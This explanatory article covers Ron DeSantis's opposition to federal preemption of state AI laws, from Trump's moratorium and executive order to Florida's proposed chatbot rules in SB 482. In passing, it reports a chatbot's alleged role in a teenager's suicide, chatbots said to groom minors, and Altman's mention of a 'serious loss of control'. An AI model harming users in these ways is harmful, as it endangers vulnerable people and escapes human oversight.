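# Ron DeSantis's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

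## DeSantis's record on technology and his view of AI

Ron DeSantis, a Republican and former Navy lawyer, has been governor of Florida since January 2019. He served in the US House of Representatives from 2013 to 2018, won the governorship by less than half a percentage point, and was re-elected in 2022 by about 19 points. He then ran against Donald Trump for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination and dropped out in January 2024 amid "cratering poll numbers" (Daniel Cancel, *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers*, Bloomberg, 2026). Florida's term limits rule out a third consecutive term, so he leaves office in January 2027. In his last two years as governor, he became the most prominent Republican governor to oppose Trump-backed federal efforts to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence.

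### What preemption means

DeSantis opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law when Congress legislates within its powers. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also find preemption where federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law, or where a state law conflicts with a federal one.

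Congress can preempt state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating fares and routes so that the market would set them. But the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what they may enact. A preemptive statute must give private parties federal rights or duties that state law cannot override. Congress can also offer states money on condition that they don't regulate, which leaves their laws in force but means states that keep them lose the money. A president has less power, since an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. He can direct agencies to use their existing statutory powers, and he can send government lawyers to court.

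Until Washington does one of these things, states can legislate under their general authority over health, safety and fraud, which they need no federal permission to apply to a new technology. DeSantis considers this a duty. States "not only have a right, we have a responsibility" to set guardrails, he said in remarks quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights*. Supporters of preemption argue that a company with customers nationwide would have to follow dozens of rulebooks, and Trump has called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" regulating the industry.

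### Three laws on technology companies

DeSantis spent years testing how far a state can go against technology companies before he took up AI. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (2026) places Florida among the most aggressive states on technology and notes that it started early. His laws have had very mixed results in court.

DeSantis signed SB 7072, on social media moderation, in May 2021, four months after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump. The law barred large platforms from banning candidates for office and limited what they could do with posts by or about candidates or by "journalistic enterprises". Fines ran to $250,000 a day for banning a statewide candidate and $25,000 a day for a local one, Fortune (2021) reported, and the attorney general could sue under the state's law on unfair trade practices. At the signing, DeSantis said that Silicon Valley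 companies had a power over the population with "no precedent in American history". The Florida Governor's Office (2021) release included praise for acting "while our federal government idly sits by", much the same argument that DeSantis made about AI four years later.

SB 7072 faced its own preemption problem. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from lawsuits over material they remove in good faith, and Fortune (2021) noted on the day of the signing that federal law prevails in a conflict. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued within days. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, kept most of it blocked because it likely violated the First Amendment. The digital-rights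 group EFF (2022) welcomed the decision as a win for free speech.

The Supreme Court heard the case together with one from Texas. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, in July 2024, it set aside both appeals rulings because neither court had considered everything the two statutes covered, as a challenge to a whole law requires. Florida did not lose outright, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform's selection of posts for its main feed is itself expression, and that a state may not interfere with it merely to get a better balance of views. That leaves the core of SB 7072 legally vulnerable.

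The Florida Digital Bill of Rights, SB 262, followed in June 2023. *Surveilling Big Tech* (Self, 2023) describes it as a data privacy statute with anti-censorship provisions, which Florida passed as a sequel to SB 7072 after the Eleventh Circuit had ruled against that law. RedState's *DeSantis Signs 'Digital Bill of Rights' Law to Protect Floridians* (2023) wrote approvingly of Floridians' new rights to confirm what personal data a company holds on them, to see it and to delete it. They can also opt out of its sale. Most of the duties fall only on companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also rely largely on online advertising for revenue, run a big app store or sell voice-controlled smart speakers. The law took effect in July 2024 without an injunction, and in October 2025 the attorney general used it to sue Roku, which makes streaming devices, over children's data.

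In 2024, DeSantis vetoed a bill that would have barred children under 16 from social media platforms even with a parent's consent. He signed a replacement, HB 3, the same month. HB 3 bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It applies only to platforms that young people use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one feature the law classes as addictive.

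The same two trade groups sued again. In June 2025, federal judge Mark Walker in Tallahassee blocked enforcement of HB 3, finding it "likely unconstitutional" (Calvert 2026, *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*). Walker reasoned that young people have First Amendment rights even without their parents' consent, and that Florida had less restrictive ways to address addictive design. He also rejected the state's attempt to enforce the law against Snapchat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*. In November 2025, an Eleventh Circuit panel voted two to one to let the state enforce HB 3 during the appeal. The dissenting judge objected that platforms would have to demand identification from every user, including adults (WUSF 2025).

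Florida then won its appeal on 14 October 2026, when a panel ruled three to zero that HB 3 is probably constitutional and overturned Walker's injunction, according to *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Free Speech Center. The judges thought the law was "likely" content-neutral, which matters because courts are far more forgiving of rules about how a product works than of rules about what people may say on it. Florida can enforce HB 3 for now, while the lawsuit returns to Tallahassee for a full hearing. NetChoice has said it is weighing its options.

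### A campaign video and the first AI laws

DeSantis's first prominent encounter with generative AI was as a user. In June 2023 his presidential campaign's "War Room" account on Twitter posted a video attacking Trump for not firing Anthony Fauci, the scientist who became the public face of the federal response to Covid-19. The video included a collage of six pictures of the two men together. Three were genuine photographs, and the news agency AFP reported that the other three, which showed Trump embracing Fauci, appeared to be AI-generated. One clue was garbled lettering on a White House sign. Image forensics specialists agreed with AFP's assessment.

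The campaign did not apologize. Its defenders replied that Trump's side had also spread fake pictures, including one of DeSantis riding a rhinoceros (a pun on RINO, "Republican in name only"). The comparison is weak, since nobody would mistake the rhinoceros picture for a photograph, while the Fauci pictures appeared unlabeled among real ones. The episode makes DeSantis an awkward messenger on deepfakes, the realistic AI fakes of real people, but it does not refute what he later said about them.

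Ten months later, in April 2024, he signed HB 919, a law restricting roughly this practice. It covers political advertisements with AI-generated content that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot measure. Such advertisements must state prominently that AI created them in whole or in part. Omitting the statement is a misdemeanor and can also bring a civil fine. The Fauci pictures closely fit the law's description of AI content, but Florida defines a political advertisement as a paid one, so the law might not cover an ordinary post on a campaign's account.

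Another 2024 law, SB 1680, made it a felony to create, possess or knowingly view what the statute calls "generated child pornography," which is a computer-made sexual image of a fictitious child whom a reasonable person would take for real. This closed a gap in older laws, which were written for cases with a real victim. SB 1680 also set up the Government Technology Modernization Council, an advisory body that studies AI and other new technology and recommends legislation.

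Florida enacted HB 1161 in 2025. It is known as Brooke's Law after Brooke Curry, a former Jacksonville mayor's daughter who was the target of a deepfake as a teenager. The law requires websites and apps that host users' content to offer a way to report nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Trump had signed a federal law with the same deadline, the Take It Down Act, that May, so state and federal rules coexist on this subject.

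These statutes are narrow. Each punishes or remedies one kind of misuse, and none regulates how developers build or test AI models. In June 2025, DeSantis vetoed HB 827, which would have required the state's commerce department to study how AI and automation affect jobs, a concern he soon took up himself. He wrote that such a report "would likely be obsolete by the time it was published", according to Florida Politics.

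### "The biggest issue"

Within weeks of that veto, he was talking about AI at nearly every stop. On 28 July 2025 he said, "I think this is, like, the biggest issue that's facing our society," and he also called it the biggest issue for the economy (WUWF, *Gov. DeSantis eyes AI plan*, 2025). He had no plan yet and was not sure he would need legislation.

DeSantis told a conservative conference that September that he welcomes technologies that "enhance the human experience" but not those that would "supplant" it, as quoted in NTD's *DeSantis Announces 'Individual Bill of Rights' to Protect Floridians From AI* (2025). He has repeated this distinction ever since. It works better as a statement of priorities than as a test, since the same chatbot can help one student think and do the thinking for another. DeSantis seems to have the second student in mind. "Are we just going to rely on computers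 to do all of our thinking?" he asked in Gainesville, where he also complained that Grok, the chatbot on X, had miscounted the University of Florida's championships, Florida Politics reported. In his last State of the State address, in January 2026, he put the point in religious terms, saying that Floridians must go on thinking for themselves as "human beings that are made in the image of God" (Saunders, *Gov. DeSantis touts accomplishments in his final State of the State address*, 2026).

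DeSantis's main concern about AI and jobs is its effect on people with degrees. In July 2025 he asked what happens to graduates when AI takes over the "grunt work" on which they used to start (Gollon, 2025, *Ron DeSantis Suggests Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*). In November he gave accounting as an example and argued that government should not subsidize a technology that could put people out of work (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Cautions Against Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Jobs*). He gave no figures and described this as what "a lot of people are saying". By January he was promising that Floridians would not become "roadkills of AI", as Cancel reported.

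DeSantis bases his warnings about children on particular cases, most often that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Central Florida who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with invented characters. The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, spoke beside DeSantis when he announced his proposals for Florida in December 2025. At that event, he said AI "could set off an age of darkness and deceit" because "human nature is what it is" and the temptation to misuse such a tool would be huge.

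DeSantis's criticisms of technology share an objection to big tech companies making decisions for everyone else. He said in 2025 that he did not want Americans' pursuit of happiness "subordinated to the whims of these big tech guys", and he has spoken repeatedly of "tech overlords". In 2021 he accused the companies of suppressing opinions, and he now accuses them of remaking society without asking anyone.

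The clearest example came in October 2026, after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us," DeSantis replied, as quoted in International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026). Florida had already sued Altman and OpenAI in June, as *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* (Atterbury and Leonard, 2026) reported. DeSantis also called many AI developers "transhumanists", people who want technology to carry humanity past its natural limits. He said they would be comfortable with machines that count as sentient individuals and displace human beings from their central place. That description caricatures a large industry, but it shows his fear that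 AI will make human beings less central.

### Benefits, and loss of control

DeSantis acknowledges that AI has uses. He has said that Florida "can't put our head in the sand", and he has used Grok to find a football game. In response to talk of AI curing cancer, he said, "I hope so. I think that would be great". He has since become more doubtful about AI in medicine. In October 2026 he argued that hospitals and insurers buy AI because they can make money from it, "with the patient getting lost in the shuffle", objecting to who gains from the tools rather than to how well they diagnose. He is most supportive of AI in defense. At a roundtable in Sarasota in early 2026, he said that if AI helps the United States keep a military advantage over China, "Great. I'm all for it." He then asked why that should excuse chatbots that "sexually groom minors online", as quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Governor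 DeSantis renews warning of A.I. accessibility*.

He has not made human extinction, or AI systems escaping human control, a theme of his public case. Citizen Portal's *DeSantis warns of AI risks, proposes consumer 'bill of rights'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a January event, reports that he mentioned a danger of "losing control", but the phrase is not a quotation from him. His exchange with Altman is better evidence. Altman had distinguished everyday harms such as hacks and scams, which he thought the world should tolerate, from "really catastrophic risks", including a "serious loss of control". DeSantis focused on the everyday harms and on Altman's standing to accept them on other people's behalf, and did not take up the admission of catastrophic risk from the head of a leading AI company. When he speaks of displacement, he means people losing their work, their judgment and their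 place at the center of things, harms that a state legislature can at least try to address.

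## His case against each federal attempt to block state laws

Starting in May 2025, Trump and his allies in Washington tried five ways of stopping states from regulating AI. DeSantis opposed these attempts, arguing that only Congress can preempt state law, that preemption without federal rules frees technology companies from any rules, and that voters dislike preemption.

### The ten-year moratorium

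The first attempt was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025. The clause would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing existing or new laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology, so they could have prosecuted a fraud committed with a chatbot. They could not have enforced most rules written specifically for chatbots, and the clause provided no federal oversight to replace those rules (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

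Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the budget rules that let them pass the bill by a simple majority. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

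DeSantis was among the opponents that summer, according to WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention*. He explained his opposition more fully in early December, when he had his own AI proposals to defend and Trump's allies were still trying to revive the ban. He wrote on X that he opposed "stripping Florida of our ability to legislate", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer*. In The Villages, a large retirement community, he said a ten-year ban would let a handful of tech companies "drive the train, and we're just along for the ride".

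### The defense bill

The second attempt was to put preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress always passes that bill, and lawmakers who opposed preemption would have had to vote against all of it. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that they wanted to preempt some state AI laws and head off new rules in New York and California. Trump publicly endorsed the idea on 18 November. DeSantis responded that taking AI regulation away from the states would be a subsidy to Big Tech.

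The plan failed within two weeks. Scalise conceded on 2 December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told the Washington Examiner that "both sides are kind of dug in". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called the plan "a terrible provision". Scalise said he would look for another bill to attach it to.

### The case for one rulebook

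On 8 December Trump announced that he would instead sign an executive order that week, saying there must be "only One Rulebook" and that no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something".

There is a serious argument for preemption. A developer usually offers one model to the whole country and can't easily build a separate version for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. In the order, Trump objected to state laws that "regulate beyond State borders" and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false results. DeSantis has some sympathy with this complaint, and has said that the White House was worried about California and Colorado "doing really crazy things".

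Sacks put more weight on the cost to small firms. "You have 50 different states running in 50 different directions," he said in an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), adding that startups would struggle to comply. This is awkward for DeSantis because a patchwork of state rules could protect the companies he attacks, such as Google, which can afford lawyers in every state when a startup can't.

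Another argument for preemption is competition with China. Trump said the United States was ahead of every other country in AI but would not stay there if 50 states had a say in the approval process. The order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy". If that is right, a state that slows American developers harms the whole country, and its legislators have little reason to consider that harm.

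The talk of approvals is exaggerated, though. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes state laws that require safety protocols for the most advanced models or limit how chatbots deal with children. Companies can meet these requirements without getting a state's permission before each release. The burden on startups is also lighter where a law covers only developers of large advanced models, as the California and New York laws do, but heavier for chatbot rules, since many small companies build chatbots. The moratorium that Trump's allies had tried to pass contained no rulebook.

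DeSantis replied on X within hours, using all three of his arguments. Route Fifty's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* called his post an indirect response. DeSantis wrote that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, though Congress "could, theoretically". He argued that Congress had proposed no "coherent regulatory scheme" and only wanted to block the states for ten years, which would be "an AI amnesty". He doubted that Congress had the votes, because the idea was "so unpopular with the public".

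### What the executive order can do

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Four days later, at Florida Atlantic University, DeSantis repeated that Congress can preempt states through legislation under Article I of the Constitution, but "you can't do it through executive order" (The Capitolist's *Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's order, DeSantis says*). He is right, and Trump implicitly conceded the point by directing his advisers in the order to draft preemptive legislation for Congress. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) accused news outlets of failing a basic civics test when they reported that Trump had blocked state laws.

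But the order gives the federal government several ways to pressure states without preempting their laws. The most direct is litigation by an AI Litigation Task Force, which Trump told the attorney general to set up solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A judge, rather than the president, would decide whether each law stands. The task force can argue that existing federal rules already preempt a state law, or that the law violates the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against trade between states or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

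DeSantis said he didn't "know how successful that would be" when discussing that doctrine, and his doubt is reasonable. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states, and rejected the idea that a state law fails simply because it has large effects elsewhere. The task force would need to show more than that a Florida rule inconveniences out-of-state companies.

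The order's funding conditions may put more pressure on states. The order tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to deny the states on that list any federal broadband funding left over after they have paid for building their networks. Federal agencies must also consider whether they can require states that receive other grants either to pass no conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. For companies, such an agreement would have much the same effect as preemption. However, agencies can impose only conditions that Congress has allowed, and the order limits the broadband penalty to what federal law permits.

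The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It directs the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule about agencies, because courts let agency regulations override state law when Congress has given the agency power over the subject. But it is doubtful that Congress gave either commission that power over AI models, and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission would not bind a court anyway.

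So DeSantis's constitutional argument is correct, but it protects Florida less than he implied. An order that can't cancel a law can still make the law expensive to keep. Trump made little use of that power in the first six months. The White House had given no sign by mid-June 2026 that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, the Associated Press reported, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. A court fight over Colorado's law was under way by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

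### Does the order exempt child safety?

DeSantis also said at Florida Atlantic University that even if the order had force, his plan would be "very consistent" with it: "They say it doesn't prevent child safety, it doesn't prevent any of that stuff."

Section 8(b) of the order makes exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These match much of DeSantis's plan, but they apply only to the draft legislation that Trump's advisers were to write for Congress, which "shall not propose preempting" lawful state rules on these subjects. Section 3, which creates the task force, and section 5, on broadband money and grants, have no exceptions.

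Suppose Florida required chatbot companies to give parents control over their children's accounts, as DeSantis was proposing. Under section 8(b), the White House could not recommend that Congress override that rule. Under section 3, the attorney general could still sue Florida if she judged the rule more than minimally burdensome, and the Commerce Department could put it on the list of laws that make a state lose its broadband money. Other parts of his plan, such as limits on AI therapy and on the use of a person's likeness, are not expressly exempt even from the recommended legislation unless they count as child safety.

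Political restraint protects a Florida child-safety law from the task force. The White House said that it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and DeSantis did not expect a lawsuit. He may well have been right about the politics, since Bloomberg Government reported on the day DeSantis spoke that Sacks was unsure about targeting even California. But an administration can change its mind about whom to sue, and the order would not prevent it from doing so.

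Sacks also wrote on X that "preemption would not apply to generally applicable state laws," so states could still require online platforms to protect children from predators and sexually explicit material (The Daily Signal). A generally applicable law covers AI along with everything else. Florida's age limits for social media probably qualify, but laws written specifically for AI, such as chatbot rules, do not, and those made up most of what DeSantis wanted.

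The White House's response to a Utah bill in early 2026 showed how little the assurance covers. The bill, from a Republican legislator, would have made the largest AI developers publish safety and child-protection plans. The White House told him it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". An administration official told The Daily Signal that the White House's science office opposes state AI laws because it believes they harm tech companies.

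DeSantis and Sacks seem never to have debated each other directly. Sacks made a general case to the industry and Congress, while DeSantis posted in response to Trump's announcements and news reports, so neither had to answer the other's best point. Sacks did not explain why a chatbot rule for children should be blocked when a social media rule is allowed, and DeSantis left open how a startup should comply with fifty versions of that chatbot rule.

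### The 2026 framework and "amnesty for Big Tech"

The White House published the legislative framework in March 2026. It urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and to pass federal laws protecting children, intellectual property and free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026) noted that the framework came out as Florida Republicans were moving away from Trump on data centers. The framework partly addressed DeSantis's complaint that Washington wanted to stop the states and offer nothing in return, but its recommendations would have no legal force unless Congress enacted them.

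Congress produced two competing plans by June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill to preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also have formalized the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and required certain developers to address risks before releasing models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and others argued that states should stay free to regulate.

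Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier by withdrawing her support, negotiated the other plan with the White House. Axios' *Scoop* described a trade in which the White House would get preemption of some state AI laws. In return, it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, which would put new duties on online platforms used by children, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorized digital copies of real people, and age verification requirements. Blackburn's spokesperson said the plan was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

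DeSantis attacked the talks on 11 June, writing that overriding state AI laws without passing "a sensible federal framework" would be "just an amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). He added that, combined with a possible "de facto bailout of OpenAI", it was "bad policy and even worse politics".

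"Amnesty" describes the 2025 moratorium fairly well, since companies would have been free of most AI-specific state rules for a decade, with no federal ones to follow. The word is still an overstatement, because general laws on fraud and injury would have survived. It is a poor description of the June package, in which Blackburn offered new federal duties on some of the subjects DeSantis cares about most, children and deepfakes. A better objection to her package is that a law about children on social media might do little about a chatbot that gives an adult dangerous advice, while preemption stops states from addressing that problem themselves. DeSantis's post did not go into that detail.

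He also has not said precisely what federal law he would accept, though he has asked for a "coherent regulatory scheme" and a "sensible federal framework". *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight* (Jacob B., 2026) reported that he criticized Democratic plans for AI oversight in September 2026. In a post about a series of Democratic AI bills, quoted by The Western Journal, he called for a framework that protects the public from the "very real downsides of the technology" and said that letting "transhumanists in Silicon Valley" do as they like was neither acceptable nor "politically viable".

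This test rules out a free hand for the industry and whatever the Democrats were proposing, but it allows many options in between. Most importantly, it doesn't settle how far a federal law should bind the states. Congress could set minimum standards and let Florida go further, or it could set standards that no state may exceed. Companies want the second because only that would give them a single set of rules. DeSantis's talk of a state's responsibility to protect its people suggests that he would prefer the first, but his posts are consistent with either. A test this vague lets a critic reject almost any actual bill as not sensible enough.

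There is still a practical argument for his approach. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told The Daily Signal that serious laws in Republican states raise the standard a national framework must meet, and that the White House was trying to keep that standard low. On this view, states that keep their powers end up with a better federal law. The June talks are some evidence for this, because Axios reported that the administration was "feeling the heat" from stronger state laws when it offered to trade.

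### Voters and the "only guardrail"

DeSantis's political argument is the easiest to check in principle, though much of the polling comes from groups that have taken a side. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption, found that Trump voters in Utah were more likely to support candidates who protect children and oppose preemption. Because that question combined protecting children, a very popular cause, with opposing preemption, an obscure one, it can't show how many voters care about preemption itself. The institute's national poll with YouGov in late 2025 asked about preemption more directly and found that voters opposed it by about three to one, with many unsure. DeSantis is probably right that preemption is unpopular, but it is much less clear that many people would change their vote over it.

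Trump took the opposite political risk in September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, as leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and better regulation. On 13 September, NPR's Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that Trump was not against some guardrails. The next day, Trump wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was his third attack in three days on calls for AI safety regulation, according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

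Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, quotes more of the post, including its argument. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies," Trump wrote, and he called the opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. If existing federal powers are enough, the country needs no new AI rules, federal or state. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was more cautious. He said that everyone felt "a sense of urgency to create guardrails", but that Congress had to design them carefully.

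*Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers* (Turner, 2026) reported on 18 September that DeSantis still wanted controls on AI. Trump's post had strengthened DeSantis's policy argument. Supporters of preemption had promised a national standard in exchange for the states' powers, but Trump was now offering himself as the safeguard, and he will leave office by January 2029.

Congress had not replaced the patchwork of state laws by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. DeSantis has always accepted that Congress can preempt the states, so his constitutional argument would not apply if a Democratic Congress passed a detailed AI law that overrode Florida's and Trump signed it. He could hardly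 call such a law an amnesty either, so he would have to argue that its rules were bad.

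## The rules he proposed for Florida

DeSantis announced an AI plan in The Villages on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump promised an executive order against state AI laws. Half of the plan was an "AI Bill of Rights" covering chatbots, children, personal data and fake likenesses. The other half set limits on data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Martinez's *Mind the Gap* dates SB 482, Senator Tom Leek's bill on the first half, to 22 December. Senator Bryan Avila sponsored the data center bill, SB 484, which was the only one of the two to become law.

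### From the announcement to SB 482

The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) lists nine measures on AI. SB 482 included most of them in some form but left out two. One would have stopped companies from offering "licensed" therapy or mental health counseling through AI. The other would have stopped insurers from denying a claim on an AI system's judgment alone and let state regulators inspect the models that insurers use.

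Other legislators had separate bills on both subjects. One, HB 527, called for a human professional to make any decision to deny an insurance claim. In January, a task force of the Florida Bar Business Law Section (2026) was reviewing ten other AI bills and suggesting how to make them consistent with SB 482. Without the therapy limits, SB 482 would have let an adult use a chatbot as a counselor if the chatbot regularly disclosed that it was not human.

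The ban on Chinese AI also changed. DeSantis had proposed barring state and local agencies from using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or any other AI tool created in China. SB 482 would instead have barred agencies from contracting to buy AI products from any company that was based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Syria, was organized under one of those countries' laws, or was controlled by one of their governments. Sellers would have had to swear that they had no such ties. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run, so an American company could apparently have sold an agency a service built on one.

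The bill created fewer rights than its title implied. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which covers the version a committee rewrote in February, lists twelve rights, including a right to know whether one is talking to a machine and a right to stop a chatbot from impersonating a living person without consent. It also quotes a clause under which these "may not be construed as creating new or independent rights". The sections that followed contained the enforceable duties.

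### Chatbots and the death of Sewell Setzer

MultiState's *Inside Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"* describes the bill's parental consent rule as a response to the death of a Florida teenager. Sewell Setzer, 14, spent months talking with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character before he died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had told the chatbot he was thinking about suicide. She testified about him at a US Senate hearing in September 2025.

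SB 482 would have required a parent's consent for anyone under 18 to open or keep an account on a companion chatbot platform. A parent who consented could have read every conversation, limited the hours and days of use, and blocked contact with other users. The platform would also have had to alert the parent promptly if the child expressed a desire or intent to harm themselves or others. The alert requirement best fits the Setzer case, because a parent would have learned something that only the chatbot company was in a position to know.

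The platform would have had to remind minors at least once an hour that the chatbot was not human and that they should take a break. It would also have had to take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing material harmful to minors. Florida law defines "material harmful to minors" as sexual material, so the rule would not have covered a conversation that encouraged suicide, and the bill relied on the parent to step in. California's 2025 chatbot law requires reminders to minors only every three hours, but it makes companies keep a protocol for preventing suicidal content and refer users at risk to crisis services.

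These rules depended on what counts as a companion chatbot, which SB 482 defined as a system that can meet a person's social needs by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Character.AI clearly fits this definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might also fit, since it can remember users and talk about their feelings, but OpenAI could argue that it doesn't raise emotional subjects unprompted.

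The definition excluded customer service bots, workplace tools, simple voice-controlled speakers and AI tools for schools. The original bill also exempted video games, according to Orlando Weekly. The February rewrite added an exemption for theme parks, which Florida law defines as having at least 25 acres and a million visitors a year. Bots in games and parks had to stick to topics related to the game or park and avoid mental health, self-harm and sexual material.

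The bill would have given adults only a notice, although Leek described it, according to Orlando Weekly, as "predominantly about protecting Florida's children and vulnerable adults". Anyone offering a bot to Floridians would have had to tell users at the start, and again every hour, that they were not dealing with a human. Bots that a company's employees use internally would have been exempt.

### Likeness, data and schools

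Florida already bars companies from using a person's name or picture to sell things without consent. SB 482 would have extended that law explicitly to likenesses made with generative AI. A car dealer, for example, would have needed permission to put an AI-made version of a local athlete in an advertisement. DeSantis had proposed covering uses tied to "harm or sale of a product", but the bill covered only commercial uses, so it would not have applied to a fake video made to humiliate a neighbor. Florida's earlier deepfake laws cover some such videos, mainly sexual ones. News organizations could still have shown AI-made likenesses in genuine reports if they acknowledged the doubt about authenticity.

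The data rule was much broader. The bill would have barred an "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless the company first removed whatever linked the information to a person or device. That label covered even businesses that "implement" AI, and the bill had no revenue threshold like the $1 billion one in Florida's 2023 privacy law. Read literally, it could have covered a small shop with an AI booking system. When legislators revived the bill for a special session in April 2026, they added an exception for disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes, according to the Florida Senate.

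The February rewrite also added school rules that DeSantis had not announced. Before giving a child access to an AI teaching tool, a school would have had to tell the parents what the tool was for and let them opt out. Public schools would have had to offer children whose parents opted out an alternative activity without penalty. Parents would also have been able to see their child's account, either directly or within 30 days of a written request.

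### What would happen to a company that broke the rules

Suppose a 13-year-old in Tampa opens an account on a companion chatbot platform without a parent's consent. Under SB 482, the attorney general's office could have acted only if the company had broken the parental consent rule knowingly or recklessly. If the girl gave her real birth date and the company opened the account anyway, it acted knowingly. If she claimed to be 25 and the company had no reason to doubt her, it would probably not have been liable, since the staff analysis lists no duty to verify ages. If the company's own advertising system had classified her as a minor, the company would have had to close the account after giving her 90 days to dispute the decision, and ignoring the classification would look at least reckless.

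The attorney general's office could then have offered the company a 45-day "cure period" to correct the violation. In deciding whether to offer one, the office could have considered how often the company had broken the rules and how dangerous the violation was. The company would presumably have corrected this violation by getting a parent's consent, or by closing the account and deleting the girl's data. If it proved that it had done so, the office could no longer have sued over that violation, though it could have refused a cure period next time. The office could not have offered a cure period to a company that "willfully or knowingly disregarded" the girl's age.

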